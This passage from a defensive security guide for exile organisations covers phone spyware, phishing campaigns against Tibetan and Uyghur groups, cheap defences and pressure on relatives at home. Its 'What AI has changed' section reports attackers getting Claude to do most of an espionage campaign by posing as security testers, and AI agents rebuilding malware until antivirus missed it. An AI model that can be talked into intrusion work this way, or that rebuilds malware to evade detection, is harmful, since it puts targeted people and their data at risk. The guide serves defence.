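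In 2021 Amnesty International's forensic laboratory found that Pegasus had infected Kanimba's phone repeatedly that year. She told a US congressional committee in 2022 that the spyware had been active during her meeting with Belgium's foreign minister and her calls with American officials who handle hostage cases. Whoever ran it could have learned what pressure the two governments were prepared to apply. Rwanda, which denied using Pegasus, released her father in March 2023. There is no public evidence that the hacking delayed his release.

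Spyware infected Kanimba's phone even though she holds passports from two democracies. Securing the minister's phone would not have kept their meeting private, because Kanimba's phone could have picked up the conversation. The simplest precaution against this kind of eavesdropping is to leave every phone outside the room.

### Infection through advertisements

In October 2026 Citizen Lab revealed a way of delivering spyware through online adverts, without sending the target a link or message. When someone opens a web page or app with space for an advert, an automated auction sells that space in a fraction of a second. Bidders receive details about the person's device, including identifiers and sometimes a precise location, so a buyer can target one person. The winning advert can carry code that runs as soon as the advert appears.

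Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes how the Israeli company Discover-Tech exploited these auctions. The company posed as an ordinary advertiser and ran a platform, Controlium, that let spyware firms profile millions of people and then infect selected devices. Citizen Lab found with high confidence that someone had used this method to infect devices at the news network Al Jazeera with Candiru's spyware. Budington and Klosowski (2026) point out in *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next* that malicious adverts and zero-click attacks already existed, but this campaign combined them.

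*Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) separates what the researchers documented from what they inferred. Al Jazeera's network logs record devices contacting Discover-Tech, then a Candiru server that checks possible victims, then a server that controls infected devices. The researchers also recovered a Candiru file from one compromised device. They only inferred that serving spyware firms was Discover-Tech's main business.

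Accounts differ on how many devices the adverts infected. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, writes that they infected devices belonging to at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) gives 45 as the number of devices that attackers targeted in 2024 and 2025, not the number confirmed infected. The claim that 45 devices were targeted is safer until someone examines every device.

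The recovered file was also written for Windows computers, so the Al Jazeera case is weaker evidence about phones than some headlines suggest. But phones are probably vulnerable. *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (Sabin, 2026) reports new research on adverts that install spyware on iPhones. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) describes two advertising companies that may be linked to "Aladdin", an advert-based infection method that appears in a leaked 2022 invoice associated with Predator.

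These adverts did not usually infect the phones that displayed them. Discover-Tech bid on 3.77 billion advert placements across almost 200,000 apps and websites in four months, probably mostly for tracking. Tracking can also harm exiles. Smalley describes how another user of Discover-Tech's software, whom the researchers call Dark Cartographer, exploited weaknesses in mobile networks to match advertising identifiers to phone numbers. Anyone who can do that can link a supposedly anonymous phone to its owner.

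Google and the trade body IAB Europe removed Discover-Tech from their lists of approved vendors in October, after almost six years. Another company could take its place. In *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters*, Shelton calls this kind of attack "extremely unusual", so guarding against it should not displace other precautions. Still, members can block adverts in their browsers, switch off the phone's advertising identifier and delete free apps they don't need. An advert that never loads cannot run its code, but nobody has published a test of these measures against Discover-Tech's method.

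### What an attack costs

Spyware companies keep their prices private, but some offers have leaked. The New York Times published NSO's prices in 2016, and in 2022 it described Intellexa's 2021 offer to a Ukrainian intelligence agency. Dividing the price by the number of phones gives a rough cost per target.

| Offer | What the buyer would get | Total price | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, small package | 10 phones | $1.15 million, including $500,000 for installation | $115,000 per phone |
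| NSO, with 100 extra targets | 110 phones | $1.95 million | About $17,700 per phone |
| Intellexa, with foreign numbers | 20 phones at a time, 400 attempts | €17.1 million, including €3.5 million for foreign numbers | €42,750 per attempt, or €855,000 per place |

These figures exclude the cost of the state's own analysts, and NSO's also exclude a yearly maintenance fee of 17 per cent. The Intellexa calculation assumes that the surcharge for foreign numbers bought no extra attempts. If half the attempts failed, each successful infection would cost €85,500.

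For an exile, the average price per target matters less than the price of adding one more. In 2016 NSO listed 100 extra targets at $8,000 each, which a state might well spend on an obscure engineer. Intellexa's offer allowed spying on only 20 phones at a time. That limit mattered more than the price of an attempt, because spying on the engineer could mean having to stop spying on someone else. Recorded Future expects operators to reserve Predator for high-value targets because its licences are so expensive. Someone with access to valuable model weights might qualify even if they are not well known.

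Spyware companies also have to find or buy unpatched flaws. In 2024 Crowdfense, which buys them, offered $5 million to $7 million for an exploit chain that breaks into iPhones and up to $5 million for one that works on Android phones. Five years earlier, its highest offer was $3 million. A $7 million chain used on 1,400 people, the number of targets in the WhatsApp case against NSO, would cost $5,000 per person. If investigators caught it on the first phone, the attacker would have spent the full $7 million on one target.

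Defenders can therefore raise the cost of an attack by increasing the chance that it exposes the chain. Suppose a group has its phones checked regularly, and each attack on it carries a 1 per cent chance that Apple learns of a $7 million chain and fixes the flaws. The expected loss per attack is $70,000, more than the price of an attempt under Intellexa's offer. The 1 per cent is invented, and the spyware company bears the loss before passing it on to customers. But the calculation shows why an operator might avoid people known to send their phones to Citizen Lab.

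### Updates

Installing updates promptly is the cheapest defence against spyware, and a recent case in Serbia suggests that it can stop even zero-click attacks, which are among the most expensive. Attackers have targeted at least 14 people connected to student protests or opposition politics in Serbia with mercenary spyware since early 2026, according to a count by the Belgrade digital rights group SHARE Foundation, reported by The Cyber Express. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirms a zero-click infection of one activist's iPhone in December 2025 and January 2026. Citizen Lab believed that Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*. Apple released that version in April 2025, so the phone was presumably still running an older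 one, and an update would probably have stopped the attack.

Criminals now use similar tools. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, tied more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation between May and November 2026. Tapping one of its adverts on a vulnerable iPhone risked infection as soon as the page loaded. The operation targeted people in more than 47 countries and tried to steal cryptocurrency, saved passwords, messages and photos, using exploit kits that Roshan and Stein consider good enough for a state. An exile with an outdated phone is therefore at risk from thieves as well as from the origin state.

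Updates don't protect against flaws the maker has not found, and they may not remove spyware already on the phone. Restarting the phone can remove some spyware. However, Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* warns that this may not fully remove Predator, and an operator with a zero-click attack can infect the phone again. Automatic updates sometimes take days to arrive, so members at high risk should check for them manually.

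### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting introduced in 2022, switches off features that attackers often exploit. It blocks most message attachments, disables some web technologies and rejects FaceTime calls from strangers. Android has a comparable setting called Advanced Protection.

The evidence for Lockdown Mode is good, though not conclusive. In 2023 Citizen Lab found that Lockdown Mode had warned some users about one of NSO's zero-click attacks, and saw no case of that attack succeeding with the setting on. Apple told Citizen Lab the same year that the setting would have blocked another NSO attack. Google later found that Coruna, one of the exploit kits from which MoldyRoost's tools derive, stopped running when it detected Lockdown Mode. Attackers evidently consider Lockdown Mode too difficult to defeat, or too likely to expose them, to be worth attacking.

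Few people use the iPhone's Lockdown Mode, and experts examine few phones, so an attack that defeated it could go unnoticed. It also cannot remove spyware already on a phone. In 2023 the security firm Jamf showed that malware on an iPhone could make Lockdown Mode appear to be on when it was off. Lockdown Mode does not protect someone who types a password into a fake website.

The setting makes some websites slow or unusable, and members will be tempted to turn it off when a colleague sends an attachment that won't open. A group should agree on another way to share files before asking everyone to turn the setting on. The setting is free, so members who merely talk to a prominent critic should use it too.

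### A separate device

Recorded Future recommends using separate devices for personal and work use. The advice is sensible, though nobody seems to have measured how many infections it prevents. Its main benefit is to limit the damage from a successful attack. If an engineer keeps family photos on an everyday phone and their group's files on a second device, an attacker who breaks into the phone does not automatically get the files.

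A second device is most important for the systems administrator. The device should have its own accounts and a number that only a few colleagues know. Members should not use it for social media, casual browsing or messages from strangers.

It is easy to lose the separation between the two phones. If both use the same cloud account, files and messages may sync between them. If a member carries both everywhere, anyone with their location data can link them, and the infected phone's microphone can still pick up a conversation about what is on the clean one. In an emergency, people also use whichever phone is nearest. A member who can't keep to the rules may be better off with one well-maintained phone than with two neglected ones.

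### Threat notices

Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* describes Apple's threat notices to iPhone users as high-confidence indicators that they have been targeted with mercenary spyware. A notice is good evidence of an attempted infection, but it doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded. The Serbian student's notice led to the forensic check that confirmed the infection. Rade Bajić, who investigated official corruption in Belgrade as a prosecutor, also received a notice, but Citizen Lab has not announced that his phone was infected.

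Spyware warnings often arrive after an attacker has had time to copy everything of interest. Apple does not explain what triggered a warning, because that would help spyware companies avoid detection. As a result, the recipient may not learn which state was responsible. Someone who has never received a warning cannot conclude that their phone is safe.

Criminals and spies can also send fake warnings, so a member who receives a warning should not tap anything in it. Apple displays genuine notices when users sign in to their accounts, so the member can check by typing Apple's address into a browser and signing in. If the warning is genuine, the group should treat it as an emergency for everyone who has recently talked to that member.

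### Forensic checks

Forensic examiners look for traces of spyware, such as unusual crash records, strange process names or contact with known attack servers. Amnesty International publishes a free tool for this, although interpreting the results takes experience. These checks have produced most of the firm evidence about phone spyware, and they still work against recent versions of Pegasus. In October 2026, Citizen Lab announced with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade.

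A positive result is much more informative than a negative one, because examiners can find only traces that they recognise and that the spyware has not deleted. Android phones tend to keep fewer useful records than iPhones. Even for the Serbian student whose phone was infected, Citizen Lab could not rule out infections at other times. A clean result therefore does not justify relaxing the other precautions.

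Anyone who suspects spyware should stop using the phone for sensitive conversations and contact a specialist from a different device. The non-profit Access Now runs a free helpline for activists and journalists. Updating or wiping the phone before a specialist examines it can erase evidence.

Someone who examines a phone for spyware may see private photos, medical details and the names of sources, so the owner should ask what the examiner will copy, where they will store it and when they will delete it. The owner should also confirm the examiner's identity. Two months after the report on Abdulaziz, undercover agents approached Citizen Lab researchers to find out about their private lives and current work, according to The Varsity's *the spy in the cell phone* (2019).

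### Whether AI makes phones safer

Phone makers can use AI to find and fix flaws, but spyware companies can also use it to find flaws, which they will keep secret. AI has increased the number of flaws found. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The French technology site Clubic reported that month that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

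Even when the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit holds steady, the number they exploit rises with the total. At 1.4 per cent, attackers use about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities. The 2025 total was less than half as large, so the same share would have meant fewer than 700. The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled, even though most newly discovered flaws never hurt anyone.

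These figures cover all kinds of software, from office programs to factory controllers, and leave out flaws that spyware companies have kept secret, so they are a poor guide to how many working exploit chains exist for phones. Crowdfense's rising offers suggest that phones had become harder to break into by 2024, but they predate the recent surge in discoveries. A fall in prices now would suggest that AI was helping attackers more than phone makers.

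AI also makes each infection more valuable, because a model can transcribe, translate and summarise most of the messages and recorded speech from a hacked phone. An Intellexa customer limited to spying on 20 phones at a time might once have struggled to review all the material. With AI, it can learn more from each phone and move on sooner to the next person.

Exiles whose phones still receive updates may end up safer, because phone makers can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Exiles benefit only if they install the fixes.

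Exiles whose phones no longer receive updates are almost certainly becoming more vulnerable to spyware. When a maker fixes a flaw in newer phones, attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, then use it to break into older phones. AI makes this comparison faster. Attacking an unsupported phone may therefore not require a zero-day, whose million-dollar price otherwise protects obscure people. The iPhones that Apple introduced in September 2025 also have built-in protection against a common class of memory errors that spyware exploits, and no update can add it to older models. Anglano's review of mobile spyware and phone defences finds that attackers often get past those defences through risky behaviour or software flaws. Even a careful owner can't fix the flaws in an unsupported phone.

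Manufacturers support some phones for many years and abandon some cheap ones quickly, so the group should look up when support ends for each member's model rather than judge by age alone. A supported phone costs a few hundred dollars, far less than the €42,750 Intellexa wanted for a single attempt. A group with little money should therefore replace unsupported phones before it pays for any other protection in this section.

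## Protecting the accounts, software and networks of exile organisations

An exile group can lose its files even if every member's phone is up to date, because it also keeps copies in email accounts, shared folders, laptops and perhaps a website. An attacker may need only a convincing message to one person to get into a mailbox, whereas the software flaws needed to break into a modern phone can cost millions of dollars. The best-documented attacks on exile organisations begin with phishing, in which the attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password or get the target to open a harmful file.

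### Why a small group is easy to enter

Volunteers at exile organisations come and go, often with their own laptops, and shared passwords still work after they leave. Few groups can pay a full-time technician. Members also have to trust familiar names, because a group could not function if it treated every message from a fellow exile as hostile. Citizen Lab's *Weaponized Words* (2025) reports that staff at the World Uyghur Congress, a Munich-based umbrella body for Uyghur exile groups, said heavy workloads and threats to themselves and their families made them more vulnerable to digital attacks.

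An attacker has to fool only one member of a group to get in. Suppose a phishing campaign has a 5 per cent chance of fooling each of a group's 20 members, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If training halved each member's chance of being fooled, the attacker would still have about a 40 per cent chance of getting in. Training helps, but a group gets more from defences that still work after someone makes a mistake.

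### GhostNet

The Dalai Lama's office in Dharamsala, India, emailed an invitation to a foreign diplomat. Before the staff could follow up by phone, Chinese officials contacted the diplomat's office and warned against the meeting. The staff suspected that someone was reading their email and asked for outside help. *The snooping dragon* (Nagaraja and Anderson, 2009) reports that the investigation, in 2008, found that the mail server had accepted logins from Chinese and Hong Kong internet providers that none of the staff used. The office had fewer than 50 accounts, so an innocent explanation was unlikely.

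A password-guessing program broke some of the monks' passwords in about 15 minutes, but the attackers seem to have got in through email instead. They sent monks infected attachments in emails that appeared to come from other monks. Once they could read the office's mail, they took genuine messages and replaced the attachments with infected ones. They deliberately targeted the system administrators.

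Researchers then traced the infections to the servers that controlled them. The attackers had not secured the web pages they used to give commands, so the researchers could see a list of victims. Information Warfare Monitor's *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) counts at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. Nearly a third were high-value targets, such as computers in embassies and foreign ministries. The attackers could search files and switch on microphones and webcams. Only 11 of 34 antivirus products recognised the malware in one Word document sent to a Tibetan support group.

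A second family of malware in the Dalai Lama's office uploaded a list of thousands of email addresses and a document on his envoy's negotiating position with China. The investigators also heard about a young woman who had worked for Drewla, a Tibetan group that chatted online with people in China. Chinese officers detained her for two months when she went home and showed her transcripts of her chats going back years. One of Drewla's computers was infected, but the officers could also have obtained the transcripts from the Chinese end of the conversations.

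Nagaraja and Anderson blame agents of the Chinese state. Information Warfare Monitor is more cautious, because the attackers could have routed their traffic through someone else's computer in China. The warning to the diplomat is good evidence that the Chinese government had the office's email, though it does not show who ran the infections in 103 countries. Nagaraja and Anderson also thought one capable, motivated person could have carried out the same attack. That possibility seems even more relevant now that AI can do much of the work.

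### Hacking sold by the inbox

In February 2024 somebody published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the police and intelligence services. Two employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press (Bajak and Kang, 2024, *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike*). Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has high confidence that the files are genuine.

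Turquoise Roof's *SPYWARE-AS-A-SERVICE* (2024) reports that i-Soon used the hacked inboxes of exiled Tibetans as a case study to advertise software that searches stolen email and maps the owners' contacts. In a draft contract, i-Soon also offered to help police in Xinjiang track Uyghurs abroad with hacked airline, phone and government records, though Bajak and Kang could not tell whether anyone had signed it.

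US prosecutors charged eight employees of the company i-Soon and two Chinese officials in March 2025. *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that i-Soon worked for at least 43 police and state security bureaus and billed them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each inbox it broke into. All ten defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

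At these prices, breaking into an inbox may not be cheaper than trying to infect a phone with mercenary spyware. But i-Soon's customers paid only for successful break-ins, and the company risked little by trying again, because a failed phishing email doesn't reveal an expensive software flaw.

Prosecutors also say that i-Soon sometimes hacked people on its own initiative and then looked for a bureau to buy the data. A contractor may therefore attack an exile group that no official has asked about because it expects to find a buyer. A threat assessment based only on what the state wants would miss this risk.

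### The hijacked Uyghur text editor

On 5 March 2025, Google warned members of the World Uyghur Congress about government-backed attacks on their accounts. Soon afterwards, several senior members found an email that seemed to come from a contact at a partner organisation and asked them to download and test a Uyghur-language text editor. The editor was real, and its developer had worked with the Congress before, but someone had added a back door to this copy.

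Opening the program would have installed the back door and set it to run on a schedule. The back door would then have sent the attackers details of the computer and waited for instructions, which could include copying files or installing more tools. Citizen Lab did not consider the malware particularly advanced, and does not report that any of the members installed it. The attackers put most of their effort into making the approach believable. By May 2024, ten months before the emails, they had begun registering web addresses that imitated the developer's name.

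Many common word processors support Uyghur poorly, and few people in the diaspora have both the skill and the motivation to write alternatives. Exiles who stop trusting these alternatives may have nothing else to use. Citizen Lab did not formally attribute the attack but found that its methods and targets closely matched the Chinese government's activities.

Attackers have exploited trust in this way for years. Citizen Lab's *Permission to Spy* (2013) describes how attackers emailed a prominent Tibetan an infected copy of the messaging app KakaoTalk. They reused a genuine private email containing advice from a security expert in the Tibetan community.

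### False journalists and a stolen story

Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales*, published in April 2026, describes two groups that tried to break into the email accounts of exiles and journalists who write about them. Citizen Lab has high confidence that both groups are affiliated with the Chinese government and medium confidence that they are contractors.

The larger group used more than a hundred web addresses against dozens of people over nine months. In April 2025 Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from a well-known Uyghur film director, followed by an email inviting him to preview a documentary. He checked that the film company in the link existed, then clicked. When the page asked for his Google password, he became suspicious and closed it. A fake Google security alert arrived later, but it was in Traditional Chinese characters, which he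 doesn't read.

The same group posed as staff of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which had just published an investigation into China's pursuit of exiles. An impersonator contacted an employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project on Signal. The employee asked for an email as verification, and the impersonator sent one. The email didn't confirm the sender's identity, because the attacker controlled both accounts.

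The smaller group targeted journalists, using a news story as cover. On 4 June 2025 the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that a court assistant called Bin Bai had fled to Japan with stolen money. Someone opened an X account in his name and protested his innocence. Days later "Bin Bai" emailed Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated ICIJ's investigation, a link to documents that would supposedly clear him. Citizen Lab thinks that Bin Bai is probably a real person whose story the attackers used, and that they probably ran the X account themselves.

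The link opened a genuine Google page where Alecci could give an app full access to her mailbox. Google offers this feature so people can connect other services to their accounts. Anyone who clicks "allow" gives the app a token, a digital pass that works until the owner removes the app, even if the password is changed. Alecci repeatedly asked for another way to see the documents. After nearly a month, the attackers sent another link that worked the same way.

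### What AI has changed

The accounts that follow come from Anthropic and cover attackers who used Claude.

| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, detected in September 2025 | About 30, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies | A handful of break-ins |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | More than 20, mainly governments, embassies, think tanks and defence companies | Email stolen from at least eight organisations |
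| One French-speaking activist, spring 2026 | 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers | Access to at least 14 |

In the Chinese campaign, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators chose a target and told Claude they were security testers. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in that a human operator took two to ten minutes to review and approve. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

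The Russian group used AI agents to evade antivirus software. The agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware, and when one did, they changed and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. In the past, an attacker whose tools became known had to spend time and money replacing them. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden back to defenders.

Most of these targets were not exile groups, and the Chinese and Russian groups targeted richer organisations. The lone activist's victims are the closest match because, like exile organisations, they held lists of members, donors and supporters. The activist found a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and used it to enter at least four sites. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and then built a site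 where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. An origin state could expose an exile group's supporters in the same way.

As with profiling, the saving in labour makes small targets worth a state's time, and this would apply almost fully to exile groups. The technical methods apply less well. A group that keeps its mail with Google or Microsoft and has no server of its own gives an automated attacker little to scan, so the attacker must still fool a person. A group with an old WordPress site connected to a membership database is much more exposed.

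AI will probably also remove clues like the wrong script in Tohti's fake alert, and it can keep a false identity consistent across months of email. The errors in the Chinese campaign are little reason for reassurance, because models have improved a great deal since September 2025.

### Defences, in order of value for money

The best purchase for most groups is a hardware security key, a small device that a member plugs in or taps when logging in. The key works only with the real website's address, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could use. Codes from a text message or an app are weaker because attackers can collect them through a fake page and use them at once. Each member needs two keys, which cost a few tens of dollars each, and should keep one in a safe place. The group should also switch off weaker ways of logging in, or attackers will use those. Passkeys, which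 do the same job with a phone or laptop, are free.

Keys do not stop every attack:

| Attack | Does a security key stop it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Yes | Typing the site's address instead of following a link |
| Request to give an app access | No | Blocking apps the group has not approved |
| Infected program or document | No | Checking with the sender and downloading from the developer |
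| Flaw in the group's website | No | Prompt updates, and keeping member lists elsewhere |
| Informant with a valid account | No | Giving each person access only to what they need |

The Russian group's main method also got around ordinary login checks by tricking people into approving the attackers' device on a genuine sign-in page. Members of exile organisations should therefore never approve an app or enter a login code in response to a message. Everyone with a Google account should also join Google's free programme for people at high risk, which requires stronger logins and limits the outside apps that can read their mail.

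Confirming a contact through a second channel takes only time. A member who has no number for the person can ask someone who knows them. Tohti confirmed that a film company existed, but not that it had sent the link. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's employee let the stranger supply the second channel. A sender who keeps pushing one link, as "Bin Bai" did, deserves suspicion even if the story is true.

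One technically confident member of an organisation can download each program from the developer's official page, check it and put an approved copy where everyone can find it. The others should not install anything from an email. A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but small volunteer projects often can't afford the certificates that stop a computer from displaying a warning. In that case the member can ask the developer, through a known contact, to confirm the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Exiles who write software should publish these fingerprints somewhere separate from the download, so that an attacker who replaces the file can't easily replace the fingerprint too.

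Keeping less data limits what a successful attacker gets. A group can delete routine email after, say, six months, and remove volunteers' accounts on the day they leave. Evidence of threats and legally required records should go into a separate archive. For the few documents that could get someone arrested, Nagaraja and Anderson recommend using pen and paper, or a computer in a separate building with no network connection. This is slow and people will be tempted to make copies for convenience, so it works only if the list of secret documents is very short.

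Outside monitoring is the most expensive of these defences, but groups can share it. TibCERT, which serves the Tibetan community, responds to security incidents and coordinates digital security work, according to Tibet Action Institute's *Digital Disruption* (2024). When several Tibetan activists received fake security alerts, TibCERT could compare them and help Citizen Lab link them to attacks on Uyghurs and Taiwanese, whereas a single office would have seen only an odd email. Monitoring can also cover the traffic leaving a group's network, which is how investigators found the infections in Dharamsala. This can expose even malware that AI has rebuilt to get past antivirus software, because the malware still has to send stolen files out of the network.

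But whoever monitors a network learns a lot about the people on it, and attackers know this. One of the fake alerts went to TibCERT's own director. A group should start by giving a monitor access to login records and traffic data, and only then consider access to messages. AI can help a small team sort those records, though a person should check anything it flags.

### Signs that someone has got in

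The Dalai Lama's staff noticed that an outsider knew something they had written only in an email. This is one of the most telling signs of an intrusion, although a colleague may have shared the information. Signs that are easier to check include a login from an unfamiliar country, an app nobody remembers approving, a new rule that forwards mail elsewhere, an unknown administrator on the website, or colleagues asking about messages that nobody sent. Someone should check these settings on each important account every month.

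An account may be compromised even when a check finds nothing wrong. An app with an access token can read mail without setting off a login alert. The Russian group linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and hid the signs that anyone had read the messages. Google's warnings have the same limits as Apple's.

### The first day after a breach

The group should choose in advance who will take charge if there is a breach, and keep the phone numbers of its technical helpers on paper. The person in charge should first move the discussion to devices and accounts that the attacker probably can't read, because announcing the breach on the hacked email system would alert the attacker and prompt them to act faster.

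The next step is to shut the attacker out without destroying the evidence. A member should first photograph the list of logins, apps and linked devices, which takes a few minutes, unless the attacker is deleting files or sending messages. The member then changes the password from a clean device, because an infected one could reveal the new password to the attacker. The member also signs out every other session and removes unfamiliar apps, devices and forwarding rules, since an attacker who holds a token would still be able to read the mail after a password change alone.

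Anyone who has opened a suspicious file should disconnect that computer from the network but not wipe it, and ask a specialist what to do next. The same applies to a hacked website, because the lone activist had planted malicious code in one victim's backups, and restoring them would have let the attacker back in. The group should restore the site only from a copy that predates the break-in and has been checked.

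By the afternoon, the group should have a rough list of what the attacker could have read and whom it endangers. People still inside the origin state come first. A sudden call from an exile organisation could get them into trouble, so the group needs to have agreed a safe way to reach them beforehand, and sometimes it may be better not to contact them at all. The group should tell partner organisations the same day, because the attacker may already be writing to them from the stolen account. In the European Union, a group usually has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

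The organisation should promptly tell a member who clicked a malicious link that it won't punish them. The member knows which message they opened and when, but may wait a week to mention it if they expect blame.

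## Preparing for pressure on relatives and colleagues at home

Coercion by proxy puts pressure on exiles through people who never left, such as a mother whose local police call her in for questioning. Secure phones and well-run accounts protect only what exiles hold themselves, so a group has to prepare differently for this pressure, mostly before it begins.

### How the pressure works

Officials first identify a relative, which is easy for a government that keeps birth and residence records. They then visit, summon or arrest that person. *Going after the family* (Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, 2022) describes an Egyptian human rights defender whose father received threats and then spent two nights in a police station.

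A threat against relatives works only if the exile hears about it, so officers often arrange the call themselves. ThisDay's *Beijing accused of using spying, threats and blackmail against Tibetan exiles* (2024) describes the case of Dhonden, a Tibetan in Switzerland who answered a video call from a sibling in 2021 and saw half the family in a police station. Officers said the relatives would suffer if Dhonden did not behave well abroad. A Tibetan human rights group interviewed 84 exiled Tibetans for the same research, and 49 of them had received threats against relatives.

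The demand comes next, and may be to stop speaking, come home or report on other exiles. Officials sometimes add proof that they are watching. In Canadian parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness described a Chinese dissident whose relatives had been shown photographs of him at dinner in Toronto. Sometimes nobody tells the exile what the demand is. An Iranian editor in Europe, whose father the authorities had arrested, invited them to contact him directly. They never did, and later detained his mother and brother.

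Officials can repeat this pressure whenever they like, and may time it deliberately. In 2020, hours before he was due to address politicians, the Uyghur-Canadian activist Mehmet Tohti received a message saying that his mother was dead. He told Global News, in *Canadians describe surveillance, intimidation and terror 'under China's shadow'*, that the Chinese authorities follow his schedule and exploit his fears for his family.

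No technical defence in the host state can stop threats against relatives and colleagues at home, because they are made inside the origin state, where the host's police have no power. Encryption keeps outsiders from listening to a call, but it does not help when an officer is sitting next to the caller. Moss and colleagues add that threatening people at home costs a government far less than attacking someone abroad, and makes it easier to avoid sanctions. The host can still protest, or prosecute anyone who delivers threats on its soil.

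### What the research has found

Moss and colleagues pooled 246 interviews that they had held between 2011 and 2019 with activists from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya living abroad. They sorted what governments had done to relatives who were not activists themselves into five tactics:

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and confinement | Iran held a BBC journalist's sister in solitary confinement for 17 days to force the journalist into an interrogation over Skype |
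| Threats and harassment | Syrian agents called on families to ask what their relative was doing abroad |
| Forced propaganda | Iranian state television made the sister of the campaigner Masih Alinejad criticise her in prime time |
| Loss of resources | Egypt refused identity cards to an activist's family, who then could not work legally |
| Travel bans | Egypt stopped an exile's relatives from attending his daughter's wedding in England |

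Many families faced several of these pressures at once. In a 2017 survey inside the BBC's Persian service, 85 journalists, more than half the staff, said that Iran had interrogated their relatives because of their reporting.

The activists reacted in three ways, which the researchers trace to their commitment and the support they had in the host country. Those with little of either went silent, while those with plenty of both carried on openly. Most interviewees were committed but poorly supported, and they looked for a middle way, such as working anonymously or hiding their family ties. An engineer with no public profile is also likely to have little support, and an exile group can provide some.

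The study cannot show how often the pressure succeeds, because everyone in it had become an activist at some point. It leaves out people whom threats had permanently silenced.

Research on China points to a similar practice. A September 2026 Citizen Lab submission to Canada's refugee board, by Dirks and colleagues, draws on interviews, technical analysis and public sources. It describes threats against relatives in China as a specific feature of how the Chinese government monitors people overseas. It also covers people, including Canadian citizens, who have never been Chinese citizens but have family ties to China.

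Officials can also offer contact with relatives as a reward. In the BBC's *China using families as 'hostages' to quash Uyghur dissent abroad*, David Tobin of the University of Sheffield, who interviewed and surveyed more than 200 Uyghurs abroad with Nyrola Elimä, calls family separation "the central tactic". Chinese police let some exiles see their relatives on video calls if they comply. Victims of Communism's *China Is Finding New Ways to Coerce Uyghurs Abroad* reports that when visits home are permitted, some travellers hide the interrogations they went through, other people suspect them of collaborating, and fewer people join protests. The organisation campaigns against the Chinese government, but its account fits Tobin's.

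### A father's conviction in Hong Kong

Hong Kong has gone further and used its courts. Anna Kwok, a democracy activist in the United States, has had a bounty of HK$1 million (about US$128,000) on her since 2023. A 2024 national security law made it a crime to deal with a fugitive's money, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Hong Kong sentences father of wanted activist to 8 months in jail* (2026). Her father, Kwok Yin-sang, then tried to cash in an insurance policy worth about US$11,000.

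The father of Anna Kwok, a wanted Hong Kong activist, tried to cash out an insurance policy he had bought when she was a child. His lawyers argued that the policy was still his, while prosecutors said it had automatically become hers (EU SEE, *Father of wanted activist Anna Kwok sentenced to eight months imprisonment*, 2026). In February 2026 a magistrate convicted him and sentenced him to eight months in prison. He was the first person charged with the offence (The Star, *Father of Hong Kong activist sentenced to eight months in jail*, 2026). The court rejected the argument that this was collective punishment (Chow, *Hong Kong fugitive's father jailed for trying to cash out her insurance*). Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong conviction of activist's father a grim milestone* (2026) calls the verdict the first conviction of a relative over an overseas activist's peaceful advocacy.

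One conviction does not show how widely Hong Kong will use the law, but it does show that ordinary family paperwork can be a legal risk. Members should list every account, policy and property they share with relatives at home, and ask a lawyer there how to separate them. They need to do this before the authorities declare anyone a fugitive, because separating them afterwards may itself be a crime.

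### The PandaDoc arrests

Colleagues, like relatives, can serve as hostages. In 2020 PandaDoc, a software company with Belarusian founders, had an office in Minsk, while one of the founders, Mikita Mikado, lived in the United States. On 12 August, three days after an election that the opposition called rigged, Mikado published a video offering to help police who refused orders to detain and beat people. He and his business partner then raised money for officers who resigned. Belsat's *Belarusian top managers of PandaDoc charged with embezzlement* reports that Mikado said more than 6,000 had applied.

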